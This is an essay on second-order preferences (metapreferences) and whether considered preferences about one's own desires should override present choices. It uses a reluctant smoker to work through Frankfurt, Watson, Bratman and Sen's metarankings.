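# Metapreferences: should considered preferences about one's own desires override present choices?

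## Preferences about preferences, and the question they raise

A metapreference is a preference about which preferences to have. Philosophers also call it a second-order preference, in contrast to a first-order preference, which is between things or actions, such as tea over coffee or staying over leaving. Most people have both, and the two can conflict. Since the 1970s philosophers and economists have argued about whether, in such conflicts, a person's view of her own desires has some authority over what she now chooses or is one more thing she happens to want. The answer matters to theories of rational choice and welfare, and lately to people who design AI systems to act on what their users want.

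Nadia smokes one cigarette on her balcony after dinner. Nobody pressures her, and she could leave the packet in the kitchen drawer, but at that moment she would rather smoke than not. She also wishes she didn't want to. She would like to finish dinner and feel no desire for a cigarette, rather than want one and resist it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, so Nadia can prefer smoking even if smoking is not better. It is comparative because it ranks one item against another, whereas a desire concerns a single item. Nadia may desire both a cigarette and an early night, and her preference ranks one above the other.

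A choice is an action, and a preference is a state of mind. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* insists on this difference because economists have sometimes tried to do without it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. By that definition, what Nadia does in the evenings shows that she prefers smoking, and her wish doesn't show unless she acts on it. Even if she throws the packet away, an observer can't tell whether she objects to wanting cigarettes or only to smoking them.

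Her wish is a metapreference in the sense that Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, a collection of essays that they edited, give to the word: its content is, or entails, that she has or lacks certain preferences of her own. A little notation helps to show how it sits beside her first-order preference. Write S for smoking tonight, N for not smoking, and ≻ for "ranks above". On the balcony Nadia's first-order preference is

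S ≻ N

and her metapreference is

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

which is to say that she ranks being someone who prefers not to smoke above being someone who prefers to smoke. Logicians usually treat it as part of the meaning of strict preference that nobody holds S ≻ N and N ≻ S at once. Nadia doesn't break that rule. One of her rankings is about cigarettes and the other is about states of her own mind. Stronger assumptions about rationality might still make trouble for her, and at least one decision theorist thinks that they do.

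Whether a wish like Nadia's is a preference depends on what wanting is, and Fehige and Wessels describe two families of theory. Some theorists say that to want something is to feel a certain way about it, for instance to be more pleased believing that it is so than believing that it isn't. Nadia easily passes that test. Others say that to want something is to be ready to try for it in the right circumstances. On this view, it matters what she would do if a clinic offered her a free injection that removed her liking for tobacco. If she would put off the appointment forever, these theorists could fairly say that she has only a wistful feeling and not a preference. If she would accept only on condition that coffee went on tasting the same, she has a preference other things being equal, which is less than a preference all things considered.

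From here on, we assume that Nadia would take the injection, and that she has thought about it on several mornings and still wants to be rid of the liking. This makes her preference a considered one. A considered preference is one that a person holds after reflecting on it, so a pang of envy at a passing jogger would not be enough.

Metapreferences can concern more than health or addiction. Besides the addict, the earlier Stanford entry lists people who would prefer not to prefer what they do: a malevolent person who prefers evil actions, a lazy person who prefers shirking, and a daydreamer who prefers what can't happen. Metapreferences can also support the desires a person already has. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), whose earlier work on second-order desires started much of the modern discussion, points out that people who observe themselves may want to stay as they are. Logic doesn't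 limit preferences to two levels, either. The post *Stanovich on CEV* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what a very capable AI should aim at) describes a smoker, John, who makes a third-order judgment when, on reflection, he prefers his preference for not wanting to smoke over his preference for smoking. The same passage suggests that three levels is about as far as most people can go.

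Some economists now use "preference over preferences" in a sense that would exclude Nadia's case. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, Ji (2025) takes preferring a preference to mean preferring to behave as if one held it, and separates this from caring about what anyone desires. In Ji's example, Amy finds the dishes undone. She may mind that they are dirty, that her husband chose to leave them, or that he dislikes washing them even when he does it willingly. Ji models the second complaint, while Nadia's complaint about herself is closer to the third. If Nadia refused the cigarette every night but still longed for it, she would behave just as someone with the better preference does, but she would not have what she wants. Ji also counts wishes about other people's preferences, such as a parent's wish that a child would rather do homework than watch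 television. Fehige and Wessels classify those separately as external preferences, and "metapreference" here covers only a person's preferences about her own preferences.

### What a metapreference is easily confused with

Nadia would also prefer not to be ill at sixty. This is a present preference about her future health, not a metapreference, but the two are connected. She may want to lose her liking for cigarettes only because it leads her to smoke and smoking leads to illness. Her metapreference is then what Fehige and Wessels would call extrinsic, meaning that she holds it for the sake of something else. One can test this by imagining a harmless cigarette. If Nadia would happily go on wanting that one, she objected to the illness rather than the desire, and an argument about the authority of her metapreference is mostly an argument about how much she should care now about being sixty.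 If she would still rather not want it, because she dislikes needing anything at a fixed hour, then her metapreference doesn't depend on her concern about illness.

Moral disapproval is also different from a metapreference. Nadia may think that smoking alone on a balcony wrongs nobody and still not want to be someone who smokes. A person can also judge her own appetites immoral and not wish to lose them. A metapreference can even conflict with morality, as when a burglar wishes he were less squeamish about frightening people.

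Nadia's wish is also different from a belief that smoking is bad for her. Many smokers are convinced that smoking is bad for them and are content to want the next cigarette. Other people want to be rid of tastes they know are harmless, because they find them embarrassing or childish. Some philosophers think desires are themselves a kind of belief. They can keep the distinction, but they have to draw it between two kinds of belief, and it is less clear where the line goes. On the more common view, Nadia could learn that she was wrong about the harm and still have the wish.

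Finally, expecting to regret a choice is different from wishing for different preferences. Nadia may expect to feel bad about the cigarette by eleven o'clock, but this is a forecast, which may turn out to be right or wrong. A person choosing between two cities may be sure that she will regret whichever she picks, without wishing that she had different preferences between them. And Nadia may know from long experience that she never regrets her cigarette, that she goes in, brushes her teeth and sleeps well, and this might be part of what bothers her.

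### Three conflicts in one story

Stories about reluctant smokers tend to combine several conflicts. The smoker resolves in the morning not to smoke and gives in at night, she is clear-headed only when she resolves, and she disapproves of her craving throughout. Because all three count against smoking, it is easy to feel that she shouldn't smoke but hard to tell why.

A person's first-order and second-order preferences can conflict at a single moment. At half past eight, on the balcony, Nadia wants to smoke and also wants not to want to. She can have this conflict even if she knows all there is to know about tobacco.

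A person's earlier and later preferences can conflict even if she has no metapreferences. Suppose that on Monday morning Nadia prefers not to smoke that evening, that by half past eight she prefers to smoke, and that by Tuesday morning she has switched back. She might have no opinion about her desires. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) opens with a similar case, in which someone plans to stream one episode of a television show during a coffee break but, after watching it, prefers to watch a second. The viewer need not disapprove of liking television. The puzzle is which time's preferences should govern the action.

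*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* draws a similar distinction for economic models. It separates a person who moves between several preferences, because she has several roles or goals, from a person who has one preference and changes it with experience. In both models, the person may or may not identify with her preferences. So her preferences can change over time whether or not she has a metapreference, meaning a view about which of them she wants to have.

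The third disagreement is between what Nadia prefers and what she would prefer under better conditions, such as full information. Philosophers call the latter an idealized preference, and she may not actually have it. Even if she had never thought about her smoking, someone could claim, perhaps correctly, that she would rather not smoke if she had taken in all the medical facts. That claim would be about a hypothetical Nadia, whereas a metapreference is a fact about the actual one.

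Idealizing preferences can also count against a metapreference. Fehige and Wessels set apart preferences "with a fishy history", such as those due to brainwashing, drugs, disease or an unfair biography. Suppose that Nadia picked up the distaste for her own smoking during years with a man who sneered at whatever she enjoyed. Under better conditions, she might keep smoking and lose the distaste. Her preference would still be a considered one, because she did reflect on it during those quiet mornings, but it would not be the idealized one. People who want "reflection" to override present choices have to decide whether they mean considered or idealized preferences.

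### What "override" could mean

In a simple case, it hardly matters which preference we count. Fehige and Wessels illustrate this with what they call preferentialism, the doctrine that people are rational if they do what they expect will best satisfy their own preferences, and moral if they do what will best satisfy everybody's. Popeye likes spinach, and eating it conflicts with none of his other wishes. So he has a reason to get some, and, other things being equal, the world would be a little better if somebody gave him some. Mary dislikes spinach and has no use for it, so she has no reason to eat it and nobody has a duty to supply it. What is rational for each of them agrees with what others should do for them, but this depends on Popeye having no conflicting wishes, and Nadia's wish for a cigarette does conflict with her other wishes.

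In her case, the claim that the metapreference overrides the choice could be about what she has reason to do, what is good for her, or what someone acting on her behalf should do. A person can consistently accept the claim in one of these senses and reject it in another.

Suppose the cigarette is harmless, and Nadia wants to stop liking cigarettes out of loyalty to a brother whom tobacco killed. If she acts on this wish, she will lose the most pleasant ten minutes of her day without improving her health. One might think both that she has good reason to act on it anyway and that doing so will not make her better off. More generally, the economist Amartya Sen argued that people's choices reflect commitments, such as traditions and moral maxims, as well as concern for their own welfare.

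Now suppose that the cigarette has its usual dangers, and that abstaining for one evening would do nothing to weaken Nadia's liking for smoking. Her metapreference is right that losing the liking would be good for her, but refusing tonight's cigarette won't rid her of it. So somebody could endorse her metapreference and still deny that it gives her any reason to leave the packet in the drawer tonight. Any reason to do that would have to come from the harm smoking does to her lungs.

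Finally, suppose that Nadia has most reason not to smoke and would be better off not smoking. Her flatmate Tomas is going to the shop, and she asks him to bring back a packet of cigarettes. It doesn't follow that he should come back without it and tell her the shop was shut. She is an adult, she asked him, and he would be lying to her. His position would be different if she had told him last week to refuse any such request, and different again if he were her doctor. William James held that any creature's demand ought to be satisfied unless another creature makes a contrary one. This doesn't help Tomas, because any contrary demand would also come from Nadia.

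Welfare economists meet the same difficulty on a larger scale. Some theories equate a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences she would have if she were informed, and critics object that these theories lead economists to endorse unjustified paternalism. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* mentions this objection and points to a published reply. A defender could keep the claim about what is good for Nadia but deny that it entitles anyone to interfere. A planner who accepted this would still need some other basis for deciding when to interfere. According to Ji, complete knowledge of Nadia would not provide one, because the planner's own higher-order preferences could still shape the policy even if the planner knew everything about how she ranks outcomes and how she ranks acts of choosing.

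## Frankfurt's second-order volitions and Watson's objection

Modern arguments about cases like Nadia's mostly start from Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. The philosopher Gary Watson, who had already written a well-known objection to the paper, reprinted it with other essays on the subject in *Free Will* (1982).

Frankfurt wanted to know what a person is, not what reluctant smokers ought to do. Peter Strawson had said that persons are things to which we can ascribe both states of consciousness and bodily characteristics. Frankfurt objected that this description also fits many animals, and proposed instead that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills. On his view, members of another species might be persons, and some human beings might not be.

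### Desire, will and volition

Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly. In his sense, a man can want something even if he feels nothing at the prospect of it, sincerely denies wanting it, or wants much more to avoid it. So Nadia wants to smoke even at breakfast, when she isn't thinking about cigarettes. People want so many things in this sense that knowing she wants to smoke does little to help us predict what she will do.

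Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from her intention. If Nadia has firmly intended since the morning not to smoke, but at half past eight her desire to smoke proves stronger, her will at that moment is the desire to smoke.

A second-order desire is a desire to have or lack a first-order desire, and it can have very little to do with action. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. So he wants to want the drug. He wants to feel really inclined to take it, not just to have the sensations that go with craving. But he doesn't want to take it, so giving it to him today might satisfy none of his desires. He may even make sure beforehand that he can't get any once the craving arrives.

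A man who wants the desire to concentrate on his work to move him wants more than the physician does. His wish comes true only if this desire determines what he does. Frankfurt calls such a wish a second-order volition. He adds that anyone who has one must already have the first-order desire, since it makes no sense to want a desire to move you if you don't have it. He allows for a possible exception, a man who admires somebody so much that he wants whatever moves his hero to move him too, without knowing what that is.

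A second-order volition is narrower than a metapreference. Nadia's metapreference is to feel no desire for a cigarette at all. Her second-order volition, if she has one, is only for her desire to leave the packet in the drawer to prevail over her desire to smoke.

### Three addicts

Frankfurt calls an agent a wanton if he has desires but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons. A wanton can be intelligent and deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires is strongest. Frankfurt admits that it is somewhat arbitrary to deny personhood to a creature that has second-order desires but no second-order volitions.

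Frankfurt illustrates the difference these volitions make with two men whose addictions have the same physiological cause and who both always give in. One of them hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. He tries everything and fails. The other man is a wanton. He may have the same two conflicting desires, but it never occurs to him to prefer acting on one rather than the other. Whatever he does will leave him partly dissatisfied, but Frankfurt says he can neither win nor lose the struggle, because he has no stake in it. The unwilling addict, by forming his volition, has identified himself with the desire to refrain and withdrawn from the craving. He can therefore intelligibly say, though it sounds absurd, that the force making him take the drug is not his own and that he takes it against his will.

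Frankfurt builds his account of free will on this contrast. An agent acts freely, roughly, when she does what she wants to do. By analogy, her will is free when she is free to want what she wants to want. An agent can have either freedom without the other. A dog may run wherever it likes and still not have a free will. A man who doesn't know he is locked in has lost some freedom of action, but he can decide what he wants as freely as before. The unwilling addict's will is not free, since he doesn't have the will he wants. The wanton's will is not free either, but only because he has no preference about what his will should be.

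Later in the paper Frankfurt adds a willing addict, who is as physically dependent as the other two but delighted about it. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to bring it back. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. Yet Frankfurt says the addict takes the drug freely, because he also wants this craving to move him. Frankfurt adds that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

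Nadia isn't quite like any of these men. She cares which desire moves her, she would rather not like cigarettes, and nothing suggests that she couldn't resist them. In 1971 Frankfurt described a person's will as free if she is free to have the will she wants, which seems true of Nadia even on nights when she smokes. In lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he said that a will is free when the desire that governs a person agrees with her higher-order volition, which is false of Nadia on those nights. Whether she is unfree or merely weak therefore depends on which account one uses.

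### From freedom to reasons

So far Frankfurt has explained who counts as a person and when a will is free. He hasn't advised the unwilling addict to do anything. It may seem obvious that the man ought to refrain, but most readers assume that the drug is bad for him, and this would be a reason to refrain even if he were a wanton. To get the same advice from his second-order volition alone, one would have to argue like this:

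1. The addict wants his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him.
2. If he takes the drug, he acts against this volition, and so against his will.
3. A person ought to act on the desire that he wants to move him.
4. So the addict ought to refrain.

Frankfurt's 1971 paper supports the first two steps. The third is a claim about what people have reason to do, and it needs a separate defense. Frankfurt gives grounds for doubting it in a footnote, where he says that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Elsewhere he mentions people who intend to be nasty but are moved by kindness instead. Their wills have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, so the third step implies that they ought to be nasty.

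A defender could make the weaker claim that acting on one's second-order volitions is one good thing among others. Frankfurt says free will is worth having because a person who has it satisfies certain desires of the second order or higher, while a person who lacks it suffers from having them frustrated. But Nadia also satisfies a desire when she smokes, and the defender would still need to explain why satisfying a desire about desires should count for more.

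In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt supplies a stronger premise, that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it. He says the person faces the problem of whether to identify with the desire or reject it. Identifying with it means giving it some place, perhaps a low one, among his priorities. A desire he rejects has no place there and gives him no reason to act, however strongly it continues to move him. Frankfurt's example is a loving father who has a sudden and inexplicable desire to kill his son. If every desire gave a reason, the father would have a weak reason to kill him, outweighed by much stronger ones. Frankfurt finds this preposterous, and it is hard to disagree. Christine Korsgaard holds a related view, that a desire gives a person a reason only if she can endorse it on reflection.

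The example applies less clearly to Nadia. The father's desire has no connection with anything else he wants, and he would get nothing from satisfying it, whereas Nadia would get ten pleasant minutes. In the same lectures, Frankfurt traces a person's reasons to what she cares about, and he says that caring about something partly means wanting to keep wanting it. A man who idly wants to flick away a crumb doesn't care about doing so, because he wouldn't mind if the want disappeared. By this standard, Nadia doesn't care about smoking. But she may well care about ending her day quietly and pleasantly, and a cigarette is one way to do that. So even if she rejects the desire to smoke, she could still have some reason to smoke the cigarette.

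### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected to a more basic part of the theory. Like Frankfurt, he wanted to explain how some of a person's desires can be more truly her own than others, but he denied that dividing them into first-order and higher-order desires explains it.

Watson starts from the fact that a second-order volition is, by Frankfurt's definition, itself a desire. A person can have a desire without caring whether it prevails. Frankfurt says this about the wanton addict and his first-order desires, and Watson sees nothing to rule it out for second-order desires. Suppose Nadia notices that she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. She also wishes to go on wanting them, since she likes the company of smokers, and she has no view about which wish should prevail. She would then be a wanton about her second-order desires. Watson concludes that second-order desires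 only add to the number of competing desires, and that being second-order doesn't give any of them a special place.

Frankfurt anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that a person whose second-order desires conflict may end up with no second-order volition, and he compared her to a helpless bystander. A third-order desire might not settle the conflict, because she could be indifferent to that one too, and to the one above it. Frankfurt said that the series has no theoretical limit, but that a person can end it without being arbitrary by identifying herself decisively with one of her first-order desires. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question about them arises.

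Watson replies with a dilemma. If being decisive only means refusing to go up another level, the stopping place is arbitrary. If commitment involves more than refusing, then the commitment, rather than the desire's order, makes the desire her own, and Frankfurt has yet to say what commitment is. Watson adds that people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as leaving the packet in the drawer, without needing any desires about their desires. The hierarchy would then be superfluous or at most secondary.

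A defender of Frankfurt might object to the word "contenders", because Nadia's wish that the desire to refrain should win is about the conflict and so isn't a rival to her desire to smoke in the way that a longing for chocolate would be. That is true, but a wish can be about a conflict without having the authority to settle it, just as a spectator can have hopes about a match without having the authority to referee it. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, similarly complains that Frankfurt never explains what would make it legitimate for higher-order volitions to overrule lower desires. Watson has shown that if some second-order volitions have authority, they must get it from something other than being second-order, though he hasn't proved that they lack it.

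### Valuing and wanting

Watson thinks second-order volitions get their authority from what the person judges to be good. He borrows from Plato the idea that people have independent sources of motivation. On Hume's view, people use reason only to work out how to get what they want. In the terms of decision theory, they use it to compute probabilities and expected desirabilities, and can start from any values. On Plato's view, they also use reason to decide which values to start from, and to judge a thing good is already to want it. Watson calls this kind of wanting valuing, as distinct from merely desiring.

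A person's desires and values can diverge because she sees no value at all in what she desires. Watson's examples are a woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. More often, a person sees some value in a thing but wants it out of proportion to that value. Watson illustrates the difference with two men who want to live without sex. One has decided that abstinence will make his life more fulfilling, but he counts the sex he forgoes as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and believes he loses nothing by abstaining. Nadia could resemble either man. If she thinks the cigarette would be lovely but that she has more reason to go without, she has given her desire a place in her priorities, and what Frankfurt says about rejected desires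 doesn't apply to it.

Watson agrees that a desire doesn't give a reason simply by existing. An unsatisfied desire may make a person miserable, but this is a reason to get rid of the desire, which she can do by satisfying it, taking tranquilizers or having a cold shower. In Nadia's case, that reason would favor the free injection at least as much as the cigarette.

Watson defines an agent's valuational system as the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that a person held a value if she never felt any inclination to act on it. But they can differ, and a free agent is one who can turn her values into action. Watson says that only God, as traditionally conceived, would be completely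 free, since nothing except his own judgment could move him.

Watson can now explain why his view doesn't lead to a regress. A person can reject any of her values, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she tried to reject them all at once, she would have no standpoint left, and Watson thinks she would lose her identity as an agent. This is a good reason to believe that everyone who acts must have some values, but it doesn't show that she should keep any particular one.

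Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order of deliberation backwards. Frankfurt seems to picture a person who looks over the desires she already has and picks the one she wants to act on. Watson says people usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, and the answer may be something they had never desired. Once Nadia has judged that she should leave the packet in the drawer, her reasons for leaving it there are also reasons to want her desire to leave it there to prevail. Her second-order volition then rests on a judgment about smoking and has whatever authority that judgment has.

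This fits Nadia well if she objects to what smoking does to her lungs. It fits less well if she would also want to lose her liking for a harmless cigarette, because then she is judging the desire, and there may be no action she objects to. Watson gives examples of this kind himself. In one, people never feel hungry and get their nourishment from insipid capsules. He says we would think something of worth had been lost, because we value having the appetite as well as indulging it. His claim that evaluation starts with actions is therefore best read as a claim about what generally happens, which is how he mostly words it. Charles Taylor gives evaluations of desires a larger role, and calls judging some desires worthier than others "strong evaluation".

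Watson's distinction is especially useful when a desire could be mistaken for a value. One man feels guilty at the thought of moving away from his family, although he can find no duty or interest that should keep him there. Another was raised to think that divorce is always wrong. He no longer sees any justification for staying married, but the thought of divorce still repels him. In both cases, Watson says, the feeling comes from upbringing alone and is no more one of the man's values than hunger is. Someone with a puritanical upbringing may even side with his appetites against his conscience, because he judges that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing and no longer believes in the inhibition he still feels.

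Metapreferences can have a similar history. The man who no longer sees any point in his marriage may wish he wanted to stay in it. Nadia may have picked up her dislike of her own smoking from a man who sneered at her pleasures. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. On his view, a wish does not become a value by being about desires or by coming with guilt.

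It may be hard to know which moments those are. Watson notes that a strong desire can influence a person's judgment, so that she thinks its object worth pursuing only while the desire lasts. He also admits that his distinction doesn't separate weakness of will from compulsion. So if Nadia smokes against her better judgment, we can't tell from that alone whether she could have stopped herself.

### Frankfurt's later accounts of identification

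Frankfurt conceded that his remarks about decisive commitment were obscure, and he made two further attempts to explain identification. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes both at length and rejects them. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, from the late 1980s, Frankfurt compares identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total could go on checking forever, but she can stop without being arbitrary if she expects further checks to agree. In the same way, someone who has reflected on her desires and found no conflict or doubt can decide that one of them is hers. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she need not be certain. She decides that no more checking is warranted, even if she thinks she may later have reason to change her mind.

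The comparison with addition is a good answer to the charge that any stopping place must be arbitrary, but it helps less with the question of authority. When two additions agree, their agreement is evidence about a total that doesn't depend on anyone's adding it up. If Nadia's third-order desire agrees with her second-order one, it is unclear what the agreement is evidence for, unless there is something she would be right to want. Watson could accept the comparison, because he thinks the person is judging what is good. Frankfurt instead holds that the decision itself makes a desire fully the person's own, and to that extent makes her who she is. He describes a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance and also feels a jealous wish to hurt him. If the man decides to give the compliment, he may still feel the spite, but the conflict is now between him and that desire rather than between two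 desires on an equal footing.

David Velleman thinks that disowning a desire may be bad for people. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks the patient became ill from trying to dissociate himself from the hatred, which is what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that a person can refuse to identify with a desire without hiding it from himself, as someone who represses it does. The reply seems fair, since Nadia can reject her desire to smoke and still admit every evening that she has it. Peeters isn't satisfied, and says that people who disown a desire deceive themselves, because the desire is still theirs.

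By 1992 Frankfurt had come to think that appealing to decisions would not stop the regress. If Nadia has to do something to make a desire her own, we can ask whether she identifies with doing that. So he now said that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, and that being satisfied is just having no tendency to change her condition. She need not approve of the desire or believe anything about it. Satisfaction isn't an extra attitude, so it doesn't need another attitude to back it.

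Velleman objected that a depressed person may also have no tendency to change anything. Peeters makes the same point about boredom and laziness, and asks how a satisfied person differs from a wanton. Frankfurt answers that the lack of any such tendency must be reflective, so the person can't simply be unaware of her own state. But depressed people often understand their state very well. In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt seems prepared to accept the consequence, since he says people can consent to their desires "in weary resignation" and still take responsibility for them. James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues against relying on a person's own attitudes to her desires and proposes an objective test instead.

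According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt treats the relation between first-order and second-order desires as a criterion of freedom in his early papers, but later treats wholeheartedness as desirable in itself, as a kind of psychic health. If that is why wholeheartedness is good, Nadia has a reason to stop being divided, but not a reason to prefer one way of doing so, because she would be just as wholehearted if she stopped minding her cigarettes as if she stopped liking them.

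### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman looks for an attitude that has authority because of its place in a person's life over time. People adopt general policies, such as always wearing a seat belt, and some of these policies are about their own motives. Nadia might adopt a policy of not treating her craving as a reason when she decides what to do after dinner. Bratman calls this a self-governing policy. It is a higher-order attitude, like Frankfurt's volitions, but it is closer to an intention than to a desire. A person can reasonably desire two things that she knows she can't have together, but she can't reasonably intend to get both. A policy also lasts, so it links what Nadia decides tonight to what she decided in March and what she expects to do in June. Bratman follows Locke in thinking that such links help to make her the same person throughout, so he thinks that her policies show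 where she stands in a way that a passing wish doesn't.

Watson would find it hard to dismiss such a policy as one more desire, so Bratman answers the complaint about contenders better than Frankfurt does. But policies can conflict too, so Bratman uses Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction. A policy has authority only if the person is satisfied with it, which for Bratman means that none of her other policies challenges it. Peeters reports that Bratman describes satisfaction as a feature of the mind's structure rather than a further desire.

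To conclude that Nadia ought to follow her policy, one again needs a premise about reasons, and Bratman has offered more than one. According to Metapsychology's review of his book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he originally defended norms of consistent and coherent planning because following them generally supports much of what people care about, given the limits of their minds. In the book he is less sure that this defense is adequate, and he adds that the norms reflect conditions of self-governance. A planner's reason to follow them then comes partly from her reason to govern her own life. This may well give Nadia a reason to keep to her policy about cigarettes. It would also give a man whose policy is to ignore other people's pain a reason to keep to his, and one may wonder how much that reason should weigh.

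### A volition that someone else implants

Suppose Nadia had always been content to smoke, but one night a hypnotist gave her a second-order volition not to be moved by her desire to smoke. The next morning, she doesn't know where the volition came from and finds that she has no objection to it.

Frankfurt's 1971 paper contains a similar case in a footnote, where another person has deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Frankfurt says that both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people are each fully responsible for a light's going on if they flick its two switches at the same moment. The other person in this case has produced the craving, but Frankfurt also says that somebody else could be responsible for a person's having free will. In the 2005 lectures he goes further and says that a person is responsible for her character because she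 identifies with her attitudes now, whether or not she caused them. So he would presumably say that Nadia's new volition is her own. If identification is only satisfaction, the hypnotist's job is easier still, because he need only remove any inclination she has to object.

In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson says that Frankfurt has not dealt with cases like this. He suggests that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and that brainwashing seems to need a different treatment from compulsion. He admits in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own paper. His theory gives a plausible answer if the hypnotist implants only the volition. Nadia may think it over calmly and find nothing in its favor, in which case the volition is like the married man's aversion to divorce. But if the hypnotist also implanted the judgment that smoking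 is unworthy of her and a readiness to defend it, Watson would have to count that judgment among her values.

Bratman's theory may give different answers at different times. On the first morning after the hypnotist implants a policy, it has not yet organized anything in Nadia's life, and it has little connection with her years of contented smoking. After ten years she might have given up smoking, made friends who don't smoke, and planned a good deal around the policy. Some people would say that by then she has made it her own, and others that the hypnotist's manipulation has only had more time to work.

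One could add the condition that an attitude has no authority if another person, such as a hypnotist, implanted it. But parents and teachers also give people attitudes. Teaching notes from Pomona College include the questions of whether it matters how a person's desires come to agree with one another, and what to say if the cause is her upbringing. It isn't easy to state a rule that excludes the hypnotist's influence but allows the parents'. Such a rule wouldn't favor present choices over metapreferences, because a hypnotist could just as well have implanted the craving behind a present choice.

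Whether Nadia is responsible for an act is a separate question from whether she has good reason to do it. If she acts wholeheartedly on the implanted volition and is rude to a friend who lights up, it may be fair to blame her. She doesn't thereby have good reason to do as the hypnotist intended, and she could sensibly reconsider if she found out about him. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own*, make a related distinction between the desires that happen to be a person's own and those she would need to have to be autonomous. They also ask what would make a belief a person's own, and find it unpromising to answer that she has a higher-order desire to hold it. If a hypnotist gave Nadia a belief about tobacco and a wish to go on believing it, the wish would not support the belief.

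### Freely doing what one doesn't think best

Watson later acknowledged a further problem with his theory, which is that a person can freely do something because it is fun or thrilling, even though she doesn't think it best. Suppose a friend offers Nadia a cigar at a wedding. She thinks that on balance she shouldn't have it, but she takes it with great pleasure and no inner struggle. Nothing compels her, and she doesn't feel overcome by an alien force.

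In 1975 Watson could have said that Nadia is free because she was able to act on her judgment and refuse the cigar. But he also said that what a person most wants, in the sense that matters for freedom, is what she most values. This implies that Nadia doesn't really want the cigar, which seems wrong. She is fully behind what she is doing, even though she doesn't think it is the best thing to do.

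Frankfurt can describe the case more easily. Nadia may want her desire for the cigar to be the one that moves her this evening, whatever she thinks of its merits, and she may be satisfied with that. Frankfurt doesn't require her to have good grounds for wanting this, which is also why he has so little to say against the hypnotist. Bratman's answer would depend on her policies. If she has a policy about smoking that makes an exception for weddings, taking the cigar is consistent with it. If her policy makes no exceptions, she fails to govern herself by taking the cigar, even if she does so cheerfully. If she has never adopted a policy about smoking, it is unclear which of her attitudes would make the choice her own.

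The Pomona College notes also invite students to think of someone who would be freer acting on a first-order desire than on the second-order desire that opposes it. Nadia might be an example if we change the story a little. Suppose that at the wedding she still has the volition that no desire to smoke should move her, but that she got it from the man who sneered at her pleasures and sees nothing in its favor when she considers it calmly. On Frankfurt's 1971 theory, she would take the cigar against her will. On Watson's, she could take it freely, because the volition is left over from those years and is not one of her values.

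## Metapreferences in economics, from Sen to Hirschman

Economists took up preferences about preferences in the 1970s, soon after Frankfurt. Unlike him, they wanted to know how much a model of choice has to include to explain what people do. According to *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, economists had usually assumed, since at least Kenneth Arrow's work of 1951, that one ranking can sum up all of a person's tastes, values and other considerations. Amartya Sen and Albert Hirschman both thought one ranking was not enough, though for different reasons.

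### Sen's ranking of rankings

Suppose Nadia has an aunt in a nursing home. On Sundays she can visit her, phone her or do neither. We can write down three orderings of these options:

- Selfish: neither ≻ phone ≻ visit
- Moral: visit ≻ phone ≻ neither
- Actual: phone ≻ neither ≻ visit

The first ranking orders the options by Nadia's own comfort, and the second by what she owes her aunt. She acts on the third. She usually phones, and if the line is down she stays at home rather than take the bus.

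Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, proposed ranking the orderings themselves. Judged morally, Nadia's three might come out as

Moral ≻ Actual ≻ Selfish

Sen called this a metaranking. It contains more information than the moral ordering. The moral ordering ranks visiting first, while the metaranking also places Nadia's present habits, which are a compromise, above plain selfishness. Three options allow six orderings without ties, so a complete metaranking would also rank the other three.

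Sen needed this because economists were using one preference ordering for too many purposes. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he writes that they use it to infer what is in a person's interest, how well off he is, what he thinks he ought to do and what he will choose. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen says, "must be a bit of a fool." If Nadia had only one ordering, her phone call would prove that phoning was best for her, but it may not have been.

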